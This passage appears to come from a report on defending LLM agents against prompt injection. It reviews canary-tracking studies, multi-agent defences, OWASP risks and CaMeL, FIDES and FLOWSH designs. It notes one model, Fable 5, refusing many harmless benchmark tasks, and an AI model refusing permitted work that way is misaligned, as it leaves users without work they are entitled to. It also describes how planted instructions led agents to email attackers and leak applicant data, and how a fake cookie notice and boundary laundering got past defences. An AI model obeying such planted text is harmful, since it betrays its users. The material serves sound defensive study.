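Many connectors use one service account for all users. The MCP server for the Apache Pinot database did this and, by default, accepted callers without a login. Anyone who could connect to it could therefore use all 14 of its tools with the account's full privileges, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257*.

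Permission checks also have to cover every route by which a caller can reach a tool. Google's toolbox limited which tools a caller could use under the newest version of MCP it supported, but not under three older versions it still accepted. GitLab's *CVE-2026-11719* (2026) records that a caller with read-only credentials could run administrative tools as a result.

Using the end user's permissions would have stopped TicketOracle's planted review, because someone asking about a concert isn't allowed to see user records. It would have failed if an administrator had asked the question, just as it failed at ServiceNow, where the agents already ran with an administrator's permissions. An agent that works through tickets overnight has no end user present. Its developers could apply the permissions of whoever wrote the ticket, but the software would then have to track the author as the text moved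 from agent to agent.

### Limits on outgoing connections

The last check limits where a server may connect. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend blocking all outgoing connections by default and permitting only known destinations. If an agent needs only one ticketing service and one database, a network rule can block it from contacting the payroll system, even after planted text has led the model to try this and a faulty tool has accepted the address.

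The rule has to apply at a point the requests pass through. TicketOracle's assistant and administrative interface ran on the same computer, so requests between them never crossed the network, and a firewall at the edge of the company would not have intercepted them. The developers would have had to block the connection on the computer itself or run the fetching tool on a separate machine. Connection limits also don't prevent misuse of a permitted destination, such as the request for customer 4182's invoices, which goes to the same database as every legitimate request.

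Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also recommend that administrative interfaces require their own login and permission checks instead of accepting any request from the internal network. This would have blocked the assistant's requests to TicketOracle's interface, even those from Llama, unless the assistant had an administrator's credentials.

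## Where injected instructions stop in a pipeline, and which checks stop them

Back-end checks and connection limits are the last things that can stop a planted instruction. The instruction may fail much earlier, but most attack tests record only whether the attacker reached the goal. If an attack on the help desk fails, the reader may have left the instruction out of its summary, or the record-writer may have received it and ignored it. The company needs to know which happened before it replaces the reader with a cheaper model.

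In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a marker in each planted instruction so that software could log how far the instruction travelled. Security analysts call the sequence of steps an attack must complete a "kill chain", and a defender can stop the attack by interrupting any one of them. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) applies the idea to documented prompt injections. The 2023 attacks it covers completed two or three steps, and a later one completed five.

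### Following a marker through four stages

The marker, or canary, was a random code that did nothing by itself. In the main two-agent test, the first agent read a web page and saved a summary to shared memory, and the second agent read the summary and emailed a report. The page also contained a plainly worded instruction to send a report to the attacker. Wang classed the marker as exposed once a tool returned it to an agent, persisted once an agent wrote it to memory, relayed once the second agent read it there, and executed once it appeared in an outgoing action such as an email.

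The study comprised 950 runs in March and April 2026 on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken all five. Planted text entered by six routes: web pages, stored memory, tool results, visible text in PDFs, hidden text in PDFs, and audio transcripts. Wang compared five conditions: no defence, each of three defences alone, and all three together.

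Wang reports 100% exposure across 764 attacked runs on text, but 256 of those runs had nothing planted, so the figure can apply only to the other 508. Full exposure on text is unsurprising because the tasks sent each agent to the page or record that contained the marker. In the PDF tests, GPT-5-mini never opened the document, so its exposure was zero.

The models differed in what they did next. The first three columns of figures below come from the two-agent test, and the last covers all text attacks without a defence.

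| Model | Runs | Persisted | Executed | Executed, all text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 15% | 15% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every marker that entered memory was also relayed and executed, so the others were stopped when the first agent wrote its summary. The two Claude models left the marker out in all 40 runs. This is good evidence that they rarely let it through, though a model that let 5% through would still leave it out of all 40 runs about 13% of the time.

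GPT-4o-mini's 53% understates its vulnerability to planted instructions, which it followed every time in three of the four text scenarios. The fourth scenario asked the agent to gain extra permissions first, and this failed in 130 of 132 runs across all models, probably because the request was so crude.

The marker is an imperfect stand-in for the instruction. If a summary omitted the random code but kept the instruction in other words, the attack would be logged as stopped. An agent could quote the code while warning its user about the planted text, which would be logged as a successful attack. Wang checked 22 compromised text runs by hand for such false successes and found none, but the study's results table contains 49 successful attacks on text.

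### Model or pipeline

All five models ran in the same pipeline against the same attacks, but their results in the two-agent test ranged from 0% to 100%. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5-mini reduced the overall success rate from 53% to 3% without any change to the design. These differences count against Wang's conclusion that safety from injection is "a pipeline-stage problem, not a model-capability problem", and against the latest abstract of *Kill-Chain Canaries*, from 9 April, which similarly calls it a problem of pipeline architecture.

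The recommendations also depend on the model. The discussion in the 3 April version calls model choice "the highest-leverage safety decision". The 9 April abstract instead says this of the choice of which agent writes to shared memory, and advises sending all writes through a verified model. Developers who follow this advice still have to choose a model, but only for the agent that handles those writes.

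DeepSeek's results support the claim better. DeepSeek ignored planted text in all 24 runs where the text was already in memory, and obeyed it in all eight where the text arrived in a tool's result. A developer who tested only one of these routes would have concluded that the model always ignores planted instructions or always obeys them. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored records less than live results. That explanation doesn't fit the two-agent test, in which DeepSeek's second agent also got the instruction from memory and followed it every time.

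Wang also tested pairs of different models on PDFs. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary and GPT-4o-mini read it, the marker never entered memory. When the models swapped roles, the marker reached an outgoing action in two of three runs. Wang thinks these results suggest that Claude filters planted text when writing but not when reading, but says a larger test is needed. The text experiments are evidence against that explanation, because the two Claude models read planted instructions from memory in 40 runs and never carried them out.

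How the first agent writes the memory may matter too. When GPT-4o-mini was the second agent, it carried out the instruction in all three runs where DeepSeek had written the memory, but in none where another copy of GPT-4o-mini had written it. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word and GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it. In the AgentWorm experiments, planted text also weakened when a model had to rewrite it.

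A model that removes planted instructions may still pass on false information. Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped every planted instruction when summarising text in Wang's canary test, but as a sub-agent in Wang and Mannby's experiment it passed on forged records that misled Claude Opus 5. A help desk that chose Haiku as its reader because of the canary results would have some protection against instructions planted in tickets, but much less against false claims about what a manager has approved.

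The pipeline's design determines which steps an injected instruction has to pass through, and whether it gets through each one depends largely on the model used there. A company that changes the model at one step therefore has to repeat its tests, even if the design stays the same.

### Checks that looked elsewhere

Wang tested three defences: a scan for suspicious keywords before an agent saved text to memory, another LLM that examined the agent's outgoing queries, and spotlighting, which put labels around tool results. Wang reports that with all three on, attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek still succeeded every time in the two-agent and tool-result tests. Spotlighting also reduced GPT-4o-mini's success at its legitimate task from 63% to 50%.

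Wang argues that the defences failed because neither inspected the place where the planted text entered. This is convincing for the second defence, which examined the agent's output although the instruction arrived in its input. It does not explain why the keyword scan failed in the two-agent test, where the instruction passed through the step that the software scanned. Perhaps the instruction contained none of the keywords. The same scan stopped all 12 attacked PDF runs in which Wang used it, so even a check in the right place can depend on the attacker's wording.

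The size of this test is uncertain. Wang reports eight runs for each combination of model, scenario and defence, which would total 128, but lists only 80 attacked text runs with a defence.

According to the abstract, hidden text in PDFs also works at least as well as visible text. On GPT-4o-mini, hidden text succeeded in one of three runs and visible text in none, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion. Both kinds succeeded every time on DeepSeek. Hidden text is still a practical risk, because software extracts PDF text that a person cannot see on the page. An employee who approves a document on screen may not have checked everything the model will read.

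Monitoring was little better at preventing harm. In a compromised run, the agent usually sent the legitimate report as well as the attacker's, so a monitor that checked only whether the task was complete would have missed the attack. GPT-4o-mini typically followed the injected instruction in the step right after reading it, while DeepSeek sometimes finished its assigned task first and followed the instruction up to 12 steps later.

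Wang trained a classifier to recognise compromised runs from the agents' behaviour. It scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.57 on scenarios left out of its training. The clearest change in behaviour came with the harmful action, too late to prevent it. A simple comparison of outgoing text with earlier tool results identified the source of the instruction in all 22 runs where Wang tried it, which would help investigators afterwards.

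### Four defences on six agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured defences placed between agents. They built a system for analysing financial documents with an orchestrator and five specialist agents that retrieved filings, ran calculations, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. At first, its only protection was written rules in each agent's prompt.

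Paul and Nandy tested 14 attack routes in four groups: text typed by a user, text returned by tools, messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. Wang counted markers in outgoing actions, so Wang's 53% and Paul and Nandy's 31.2% measure different things. *SoK* (2026), a review of multi-agent security, finds that studies throughout the field differ in this way and recommends that researchers state exactly which event they count.

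The first defence was message signing with provenance. Each agent adds a cryptographic signature to its messages, along with a record of the originating agent, the task and all earlier contributors. This is stronger than the name tags Lee and Tiwari tested because an outsider cannot forge the signature. The receiving agent sets aside unsigned messages.

In boundary cleaning, software inspects everything that enters or leaves an agent. It checks the text's structure and length, and uses a small classifier to look for instructions where there should only be data.

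Role-based permissions apply least privilege to tools. The retrieval agent can search documents but cannot run code, and a gateway outside the model enforces the limit. A separate monitoring agent detects anomalies by comparing messages with a map of who should communicate with whom and looking for unexpected recipients, volumes or sequences.

The last column below is an average over the 14 routes, calculated from the results for the four groups.

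| Defence | User input | Tool output | Between agents | Orchestrator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Cleaning at boundaries | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Permissions by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

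Paul and Nandy give the combined rate as 4.2%, but their results for the four groups average 3.2%. The baseline of 31.2% does match. The 4.2% figure makes the defences look slightly worse than the table does, so the discrepancy doesn't suggest exaggeration, but either one of the figures is wrong or the paper uses a weighting it doesn't explain.

No single defence brought the average attack success rate below 18%. Cleaning lowered it most, because it had a large effect on attacks through tool output, the most successful route. Permissions lowered it least, even though the abstract says they eliminated privilege escalation "entirely". In the tests, no agent used a tool outside its role, but agents could still misuse the tools they had, as in the ServiceNow case. Permissions also reduce the damage from a successful attack, which a success rate does not measure.

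### Why signing worked so well

The 91% fall in attacks between agents is the most surprising result. Paul and Nandy explain that planted instructions cannot forge a valid signature. But in one of the attacks that signing was meant to stop, a compromised agent puts instructions in its own output, and it would sign that message with its own valid key. Either the provenance record caused most of the fall, or the test messages came from a source without a key. The paper does not distinguish between these explanations.

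The reported success rates are also odd. Paul and Nandy say that signing prevents three of the four attacks in this group. The fourth, which buries the recipient's standing instructions under very long messages, succeeded 28% of the time at baseline. If signing had stopped the other three completely and had no effect on the fourth, the group's average would be 7%, well above the reported 2.8%. Cleaning includes a length limit intended for this fourth attack, but the group's success rate stayed at 31%.

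*SMSR* (2026) tests two defences for an agent's memory. The first checks for a valid signature before anything is stored, and it reduced the success of unsigned attacks to zero. A filter that judged the content let 87% to 100% of them through. Attackers who could sign their entries succeeded 93% to 100% of the time against the first defence alone, and 37.8% of the time when the second was added. Signing thus keeps outsiders from writing to memory directly, but a genuine agent misled by planted text can still write to it.

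Signed records also help investigators narrow down which agent caused a violation. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) uses an outside auditor to examine signed messages after a violation. The auditor cannot always identify one culprit, so it lists every agent whose behaviour is consistent with what went wrong. If it lists three agents and only one is guilty, shutting down all three would also remove two innocent agents.

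### What the 4.2% leaves

Paul and Nandy found that 67% of agents were vulnerable despite the written rules. That is four of the six agents in one system, so a single different result would have changed the figure to 50% or 83%. The figure may also reflect which agents they attacked. Their table of attacks names only four agents as specific targets (the orchestrator and the retrieval, code and analysis agents), while the compliance and output agents appear only under attacks that could target any agent.

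Paul and Nandy ran 700 attack texts, 50 for each route, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three models for each route. The 31.2% is therefore close to a worst case, and each model's own rate may have been lower. All three models were old by 2026, so the comparison between defences is more useful than the rates.

The number of trials behind the defended results is unclear. The three routes through user input had 150 attack texts in total, but 3.8% of 150 is 5.7, and the number of successes must be a whole number. Several other figures in the table have the same problem. Additional runs or weighting may explain them, but the paper describes neither.

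The attackers did not adapt to the defences. Researchers rewrote failed attack texts until they got past the written rules that served as the baseline, then tested the four defences with the same fixed set. This favours the defences, because the attacks were designed to beat only the baseline. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review by Maloyan and Namiot in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. Paul and Nandy's workshop slides list that figure among the results, although it comes from the review, not their own system.

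Some researchers do test against informed attackers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) told corrupted agents how the system was laid out and how its monitor scored them. The monitor still identified malicious agents 81% to 82% of the time. Those agents tried to spoil answers to questions in subjects such as algebra and chemistry, so the result may not apply to agents that send email or change records.

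Even if the 4.2% is accurate, a persistent attacker still has a good chance of success. About four of 100 independent attempts would succeed, compared with about 31 without the defences. With the defences in place, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% by the seventeenth attempt and reach 98.6% by the hundredth. The defences therefore delay an attacker and produce more failed attempts for somebody to notice. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who finds one text that works can reuse it, and 4.2% of the 700 texts is about 29 that work.

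Combining defences helps most when they catch different attacks. Against user input, only cleaning and anomaly detection had any effect alone. Cleaning let 8.4% of attacks through, and the detector by itself stopped about 5%. For the two together to let only 3.8% through, cleaning must have missed nearly all the attacks that the detector stopped. This is possible but fortunate, and an attacker who learned to avoid both defences would remove the benefit.

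The defences caused little delay, adding 225 milliseconds to a job that took 4.8 seconds, but false alarms might be a problem. The classifier used for cleaning wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless text. A typical job involved 15 messages, and if each had an independent 2.3% chance of a false alarm, about 30% of harmless jobs would have at least one. Paul and Nandy don't report how many ordinary tasks the protected system completed, the measure on which ControlValve did badly.

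The anomaly detector adds no delay because it runs alongside the other agents and doesn't hold up their messages. Its drawback is that a harmful message could reach its recipient before the detector has finished. A company that wants to block such messages would have to make the agents wait. Unlike CaMeL, none of the four defences keeps untrusted text away from the models that make decisions, so each has to catch harmful text that has already entered the system.

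### OWASP's list and government guidance

On 9 December 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced a list of ten main security risks for agents. Two concern connections between agents. ASI07, insecure communication between agents, covers forged messages that misdirect other agents. ASI08, cascading failures, covers false signals that spread through automated pipelines and do more damage as they go.

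The announcement describes all ten as "lived experience" and gives an example for six of them, such as an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. It gives none for ASI07 or ASI08. The evidence for these two came mostly from experiments and demonstrations, though the Cline incident has since shown how a weakness in one automated job can affect another.

The list is a useful index of risks, but one attack can fall under several entries. In Wang's two-agent test, planted text changes an agent's goal (ASI01), enters shared memory (ASI06), reaches a second agent, and leads that agent to misuse an email tool (ASI02). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines ASI07 in terms of unauthenticated or unprotected messages. A team that authenticated every message might think it had dealt with ASI07, but genuine messages can still carry planted instructions, a problem that fits better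 under ASI08.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by six national agencies, recommends versions of all four defences that Paul and Nandy tested. It advises developers to sign commands, check that messages are intact and recent, validate inputs, limit each agent's privileges and look for unusual behaviour. It also recommends strict controls on handovers between agents, and monitoring of what happens inside the system as well as its inputs and outputs. Wang's results support monitoring inside the system, because a monitor that saw only the finished report would have missed the second email.

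The guidance does not include estimates of how much each measure helps, and experiments like these two are most useful for providing them. Paul and Nandy's table suggests that an organisation adopting only one of the measures would remain exposed on most routes, which agrees with the agencies' advice to use several overlapping controls.

The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. This recommendation looks weaker because approving agents that share a model, like the help desk's three agents, may fail together. Approval by three copies of GPT-4o-mini would therefore have added little protection in Wang's tests. Agents built on different models would be a better choice, especially if at least one had not read the untrusted text.

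The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Many companies already let agents do more, such as change customer records or publish software. The advice makes more sense when 4.2% of attacks succeed, because a help desk could tolerate four wrongly labelled tickets in every 100 malicious ones, but not four unauthorised changes to its customers' accounts.

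## CaMeL and designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions

A help desk that cannot accept four unauthorised account changes in every 100 attacks needs a stronger defence than filters that usually work. One approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a system called CaMeL that takes this approach. CaMeL connects two language models and gives the one that reads outside text no power to act.

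### The two-model pattern

CaMeL grew out of a proposal by Simon Willison. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides an assistant into a privileged model, which receives the user's request and can call tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results.

Suppose the user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name like "variable 1". The privileged model then instructs the quarantined model to summarise variable 1. The controller stores the summary as variable 2, and the privileged model instructs the controller to show variable 2 to the user. The privileged model receives only the names of the variables, never their contents. Willison allowed one exception, for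 cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The privileged model may then receive the answer once software has checked that it is on the list.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Debenedetti and colleagues found that planted text can also lead the quarantined model to supply a false value, which the privileged model acts on but cannot see.

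### Sending Bob a document

CaMeL deals with false values by recording where each value came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request in five steps.

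1. The privileged model, which sees the request but not the notes, writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program finds the notes, extracts a document name and an address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them out of the privileged model's sight.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns the document's name and an email address in the format the program requires.
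4. The interpreter records that both values came from the notes. It also keeps track of who may read the document.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the email tool's policy against these records.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to include an instruction to delete the user's files. The program already exists and contains no step that deletes anything. The quarantined model might try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the program accepts only a name and an address from it.

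A false address is harder to stop because it has the right format and the program needs an address at that point, but the interpreter tracks that the address came from the notes. Under the policy Willison describes, the email goes out without further checks only if the recipient is on a list of trusted addresses. Otherwise, the system can ask the user to approve the email. A policy can also compare the recipient with the people allowed to read the document.

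If Bob really had a new address, it would trigger the same question as an attacker's address. And if the attacker replaced Bob's address with that of a colleague who was on the trusted list and could already read the document, the policy would work as written and let the email go to the wrong person without any question, though the harm would be smaller.

Debenedetti and colleagues use the term "capabilities" for the records attached to each value. Hardy used the same term for the remedy to the confused deputy problem. The interpreter keeps these records instead of the model.

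### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent's tool calls must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. This holds even if the quarantined model obeys every planted instruction it reads, so trying thousands of wordings doesn't help an attacker break this guarantee. CaMeL also enforces policies on the data in each call, but that protection depends on how good the policies are.

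The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, so it fails if the user pastes in text from a hostile web page. It also doesn't make the content of the results reliable, because planted text can still distort a summary or change the body of an email sent to the right person.

Planted text can also influence which part of a plan runs. If the program pays an invoice only when it is overdue, a false date can cause the payment. This attack, called branch steering, does not violate control-flow integrity, because the payment was already in the plan.

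Information can also leak indirectly. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a program that repeats a harmless web request a secret number of times, so anyone who can count the requests learns the number. Peters-Gill and colleagues report another team's finding that the interpreter sometimes treats a value as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. This is a flaw in the software that programmers can fix without changing the design.

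### Completion rates and computing cost

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such designs, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, with attacks planted in the data. Tallam and Miller cited a 67% completion rate for CaMeL when it was new, but three studies from 2026 report very different figures.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with its creators' code and policies on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small enough for local use. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers three of the four settings and includes the newer GPT-5.4-mini. Peters-Gill and colleagues used stronger models, but they set no policies and split each task among several agents, each running CaMeL.

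| Study | Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Average of 15 open-weight models | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| *AutoDojo* | GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |

Much of the loss on small models comes from badly written programs. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program, and on one model 68% did. GPT-5.5 lost only 13 percentage points, a third as much as GPT-4.1, so better models seem to reduce the loss. Policies would probably have lowered Peters-Gill and colleagues' figures further by blocking some legitimate actions.

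Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks, perhaps associating the benchmark with attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues count 52 of the 97 tasks as refused. This count must include any task refused in at least one set-up, since the model completed 67 tasks without CaMeL. On the other 45 tasks, completion fell from 91% without CaMeL to 84% with it, a difference of three tasks.

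In the study by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 16.7% on undefended agents to 0.14%, or 20 of 13,935 trials. One model accounted for 17 of those 20 successes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successes in 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design, which lets the model keep choosing its next tool call as it works, completed 59 tasks, but the adapted CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the designs compared.

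CaMeL's benefit is harder to measure for the strongest models. None of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL made the agent less useful without making it measurably safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not mean the model is immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in large public tests. A company that chooses CaMeL for such a model accepts a less useful agent in exchange for protection against stronger attacks than this benchmark contains.

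CaMeL also needs more computation than an undefended agent. Xu and colleagues measured 93,700 tokens per task, 3.3 times the undefended agent's 28,000. *AgentSys* (2026) reports a ratio of about 7.4. Part of the extra computation comes from repairing faulty programs, which can take up to ten rounds, so models that write working programs at the first attempt should need less.

### FIDES and labels on data

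Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), gives the planning model more freedom by letting it choose one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. Software attaches an integrity label to every piece of data, marking it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing who may read it.

The labels carry over when the agent combines data. A summary of two files is untrusted if either file was. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read the first file, and Bea, Carl and Dan may read the second, only Bea and Carl may read the summary. This approach is called information-flow control.

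When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides that data in variables and leaves any trusted parts of the result visible to the planner. The planner can open a variable, but doing so makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on.

FIDES also lets the planner learn a little from untrusted text without reading it. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any of three emails asks for a meeting. A quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planner can safely see that answer because a yes or no can't carry an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting's details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. An attacker could still get an unwanted meeting added to the calendar, but couldn't trigger a bank transfer.

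Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies and none against FIDES with policies. The policies are essential because without them the planner can open a variable, read the planted text and keep acting. CaMeL's plan, by contrast, is fixed even without policies.

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% when it had to obey the same policies as FIDES, which completed 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead under those policies grew from 8 to 16 points. The tested version of FIDES did not restrict answers to yes or no, because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need that restriction.

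The formal guarantee in FIDES covers direct movement of data, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues considered blocking such inferences too and concluded that this would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read something confidential.

### Six patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) place CaMeL among six designs that share the rule that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so each design restricts what the agent can do.

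| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A hostile request can pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any results | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Get its own document misclassified |
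| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles the quarantined model's answers only by name | Supply a false value |
| Code then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Supply a false value that the policy permits |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through retrieved data |

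The simpler patterns may suit the help desk better than CaMeL. CaMeL writes its plan from a trusted request, but a ticket is both the request and the untrusted text. The company could instead write one program for each kind of ticket and let the model that reads the ticket choose among them. A hostile ticket could still lead the model to choose the wrong program, but could not add a step to it. Tickets that fit no program would go to a person.

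### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The most serious objection to these designs is that an agent often has to read something before it can choose what to do. ControlValve's fixed order of agents had the same problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures under CaMeL came from committing to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can call another tool if it turns out to need one halfway through a task, while CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program.

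How much this matters depends on the task. According to Costa and colleagues, the right actions depend on what the agent reads in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but in over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. That amounts to about 20 of the 97 tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, which these designs are supposed to prevent. If the user wants the agent to obey the file, someone has to decide that the file is trustworthy.

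One response is to write plans that cover more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, where almost anything might appear. The agents' plans averaged 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run did not use. The design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance.

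That figure is generous because it counts a task as complete if any of five separate plans worked. The first plan alone succeeded on 28% of the same tasks. The researchers suggest that future software could pick the best of several plans, but in these tests the benchmark's scoring picked the best one.

More branches also give an attacker more ways to misuse a plan. Many plans included a step to close cookie notices, since most websites show them. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model that examined the screen reported it as genuine, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site, taking only actions that were in the plan. Checking the page's code stopped only some versions of the attack, and a second model struggled to tell fake notices from real ones.

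Token use depended heavily on when the planning took place. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the full history to the planner at every step.

### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

Each tool needs a policy that somebody has to maintain. Tallam and Miller expect companies with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They work for SentinelAI and offer little testing of their proposed improvements, but their concern is reasonable. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, was also nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

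Software can generate some policies. CapLite, Xu and colleagues' design, uses each tool's technical description to identify the values that determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. It then permits the action only if the user's request states those values exactly. No attack succeeded in 13,935 trials. CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL did with hand-written policies, and used fewer tokens than even the undefended agent.

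However, the rule is strict enough that CapLite would have to ask the user about Bob's address, which appears only in the meeting notes. Nobody answered such questions in the tests, and these unanswered questions accounted for 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures. Most of the rest came from poor planning by small models.

Asking the user brings back the approval fatigue that weakened supervised execution at ServiceNow. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. FLOWSH, a research prototype mostly by Microsoft researchers, uses information-flow control to ask users for approval less often. It applies labels like those in FIDES to the command shell, where a short command can have effects that its text does not reveal.

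FLOWSH runs each command in a sandbox and records which files and websites the command uses. It holds file changes until the command finishes, applies them if the labels permit, and otherwise asks the user to approve or reject them all at once. It checks network requests before sending them, because nobody can recall data once it has been sent.

FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work, and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks, than a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not show to be safe. Task completion fell by 7.9 percentage points on the office-style work and 9.7 on the command-line tasks. In a separate test that allowed no approvals, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection. The remaining requests still protect users only if users read them,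 which is easier when there are fewer.

### Several agents and several owners

CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a messaging agent, and ran CaMeL separately on each. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

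The first two agents handled the data correctly, and their planning models never saw it. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to the messaging agent. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its planning model read the planted text as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this vulnerability if one of its tools returns untrusted data and the agents can use one tool's result in a request to another.

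Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and data, which that model can refer to only by name. The interpreter rejects any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and it keeps each value's history as the value passes between agents.

Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% probably understates the danger of boundary laundering, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and did not target the handover. The extra protection reduced GPT-5.5's completion rate from 73% to 66% and GPT-4.1's from 38% to 25%, but barely changed Fable 5's.

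Multi-CaMeL works only where each agent receives instructions from a single parent. Where agents communicate as peers or share a memory, instructions are not as clearly separated from data, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave these cases to future work. Their results, like the other 2026 results for these designs, come from benchmarks and laboratory scenarios, so they do not show how often the restrictions would obstruct a company's daily work.

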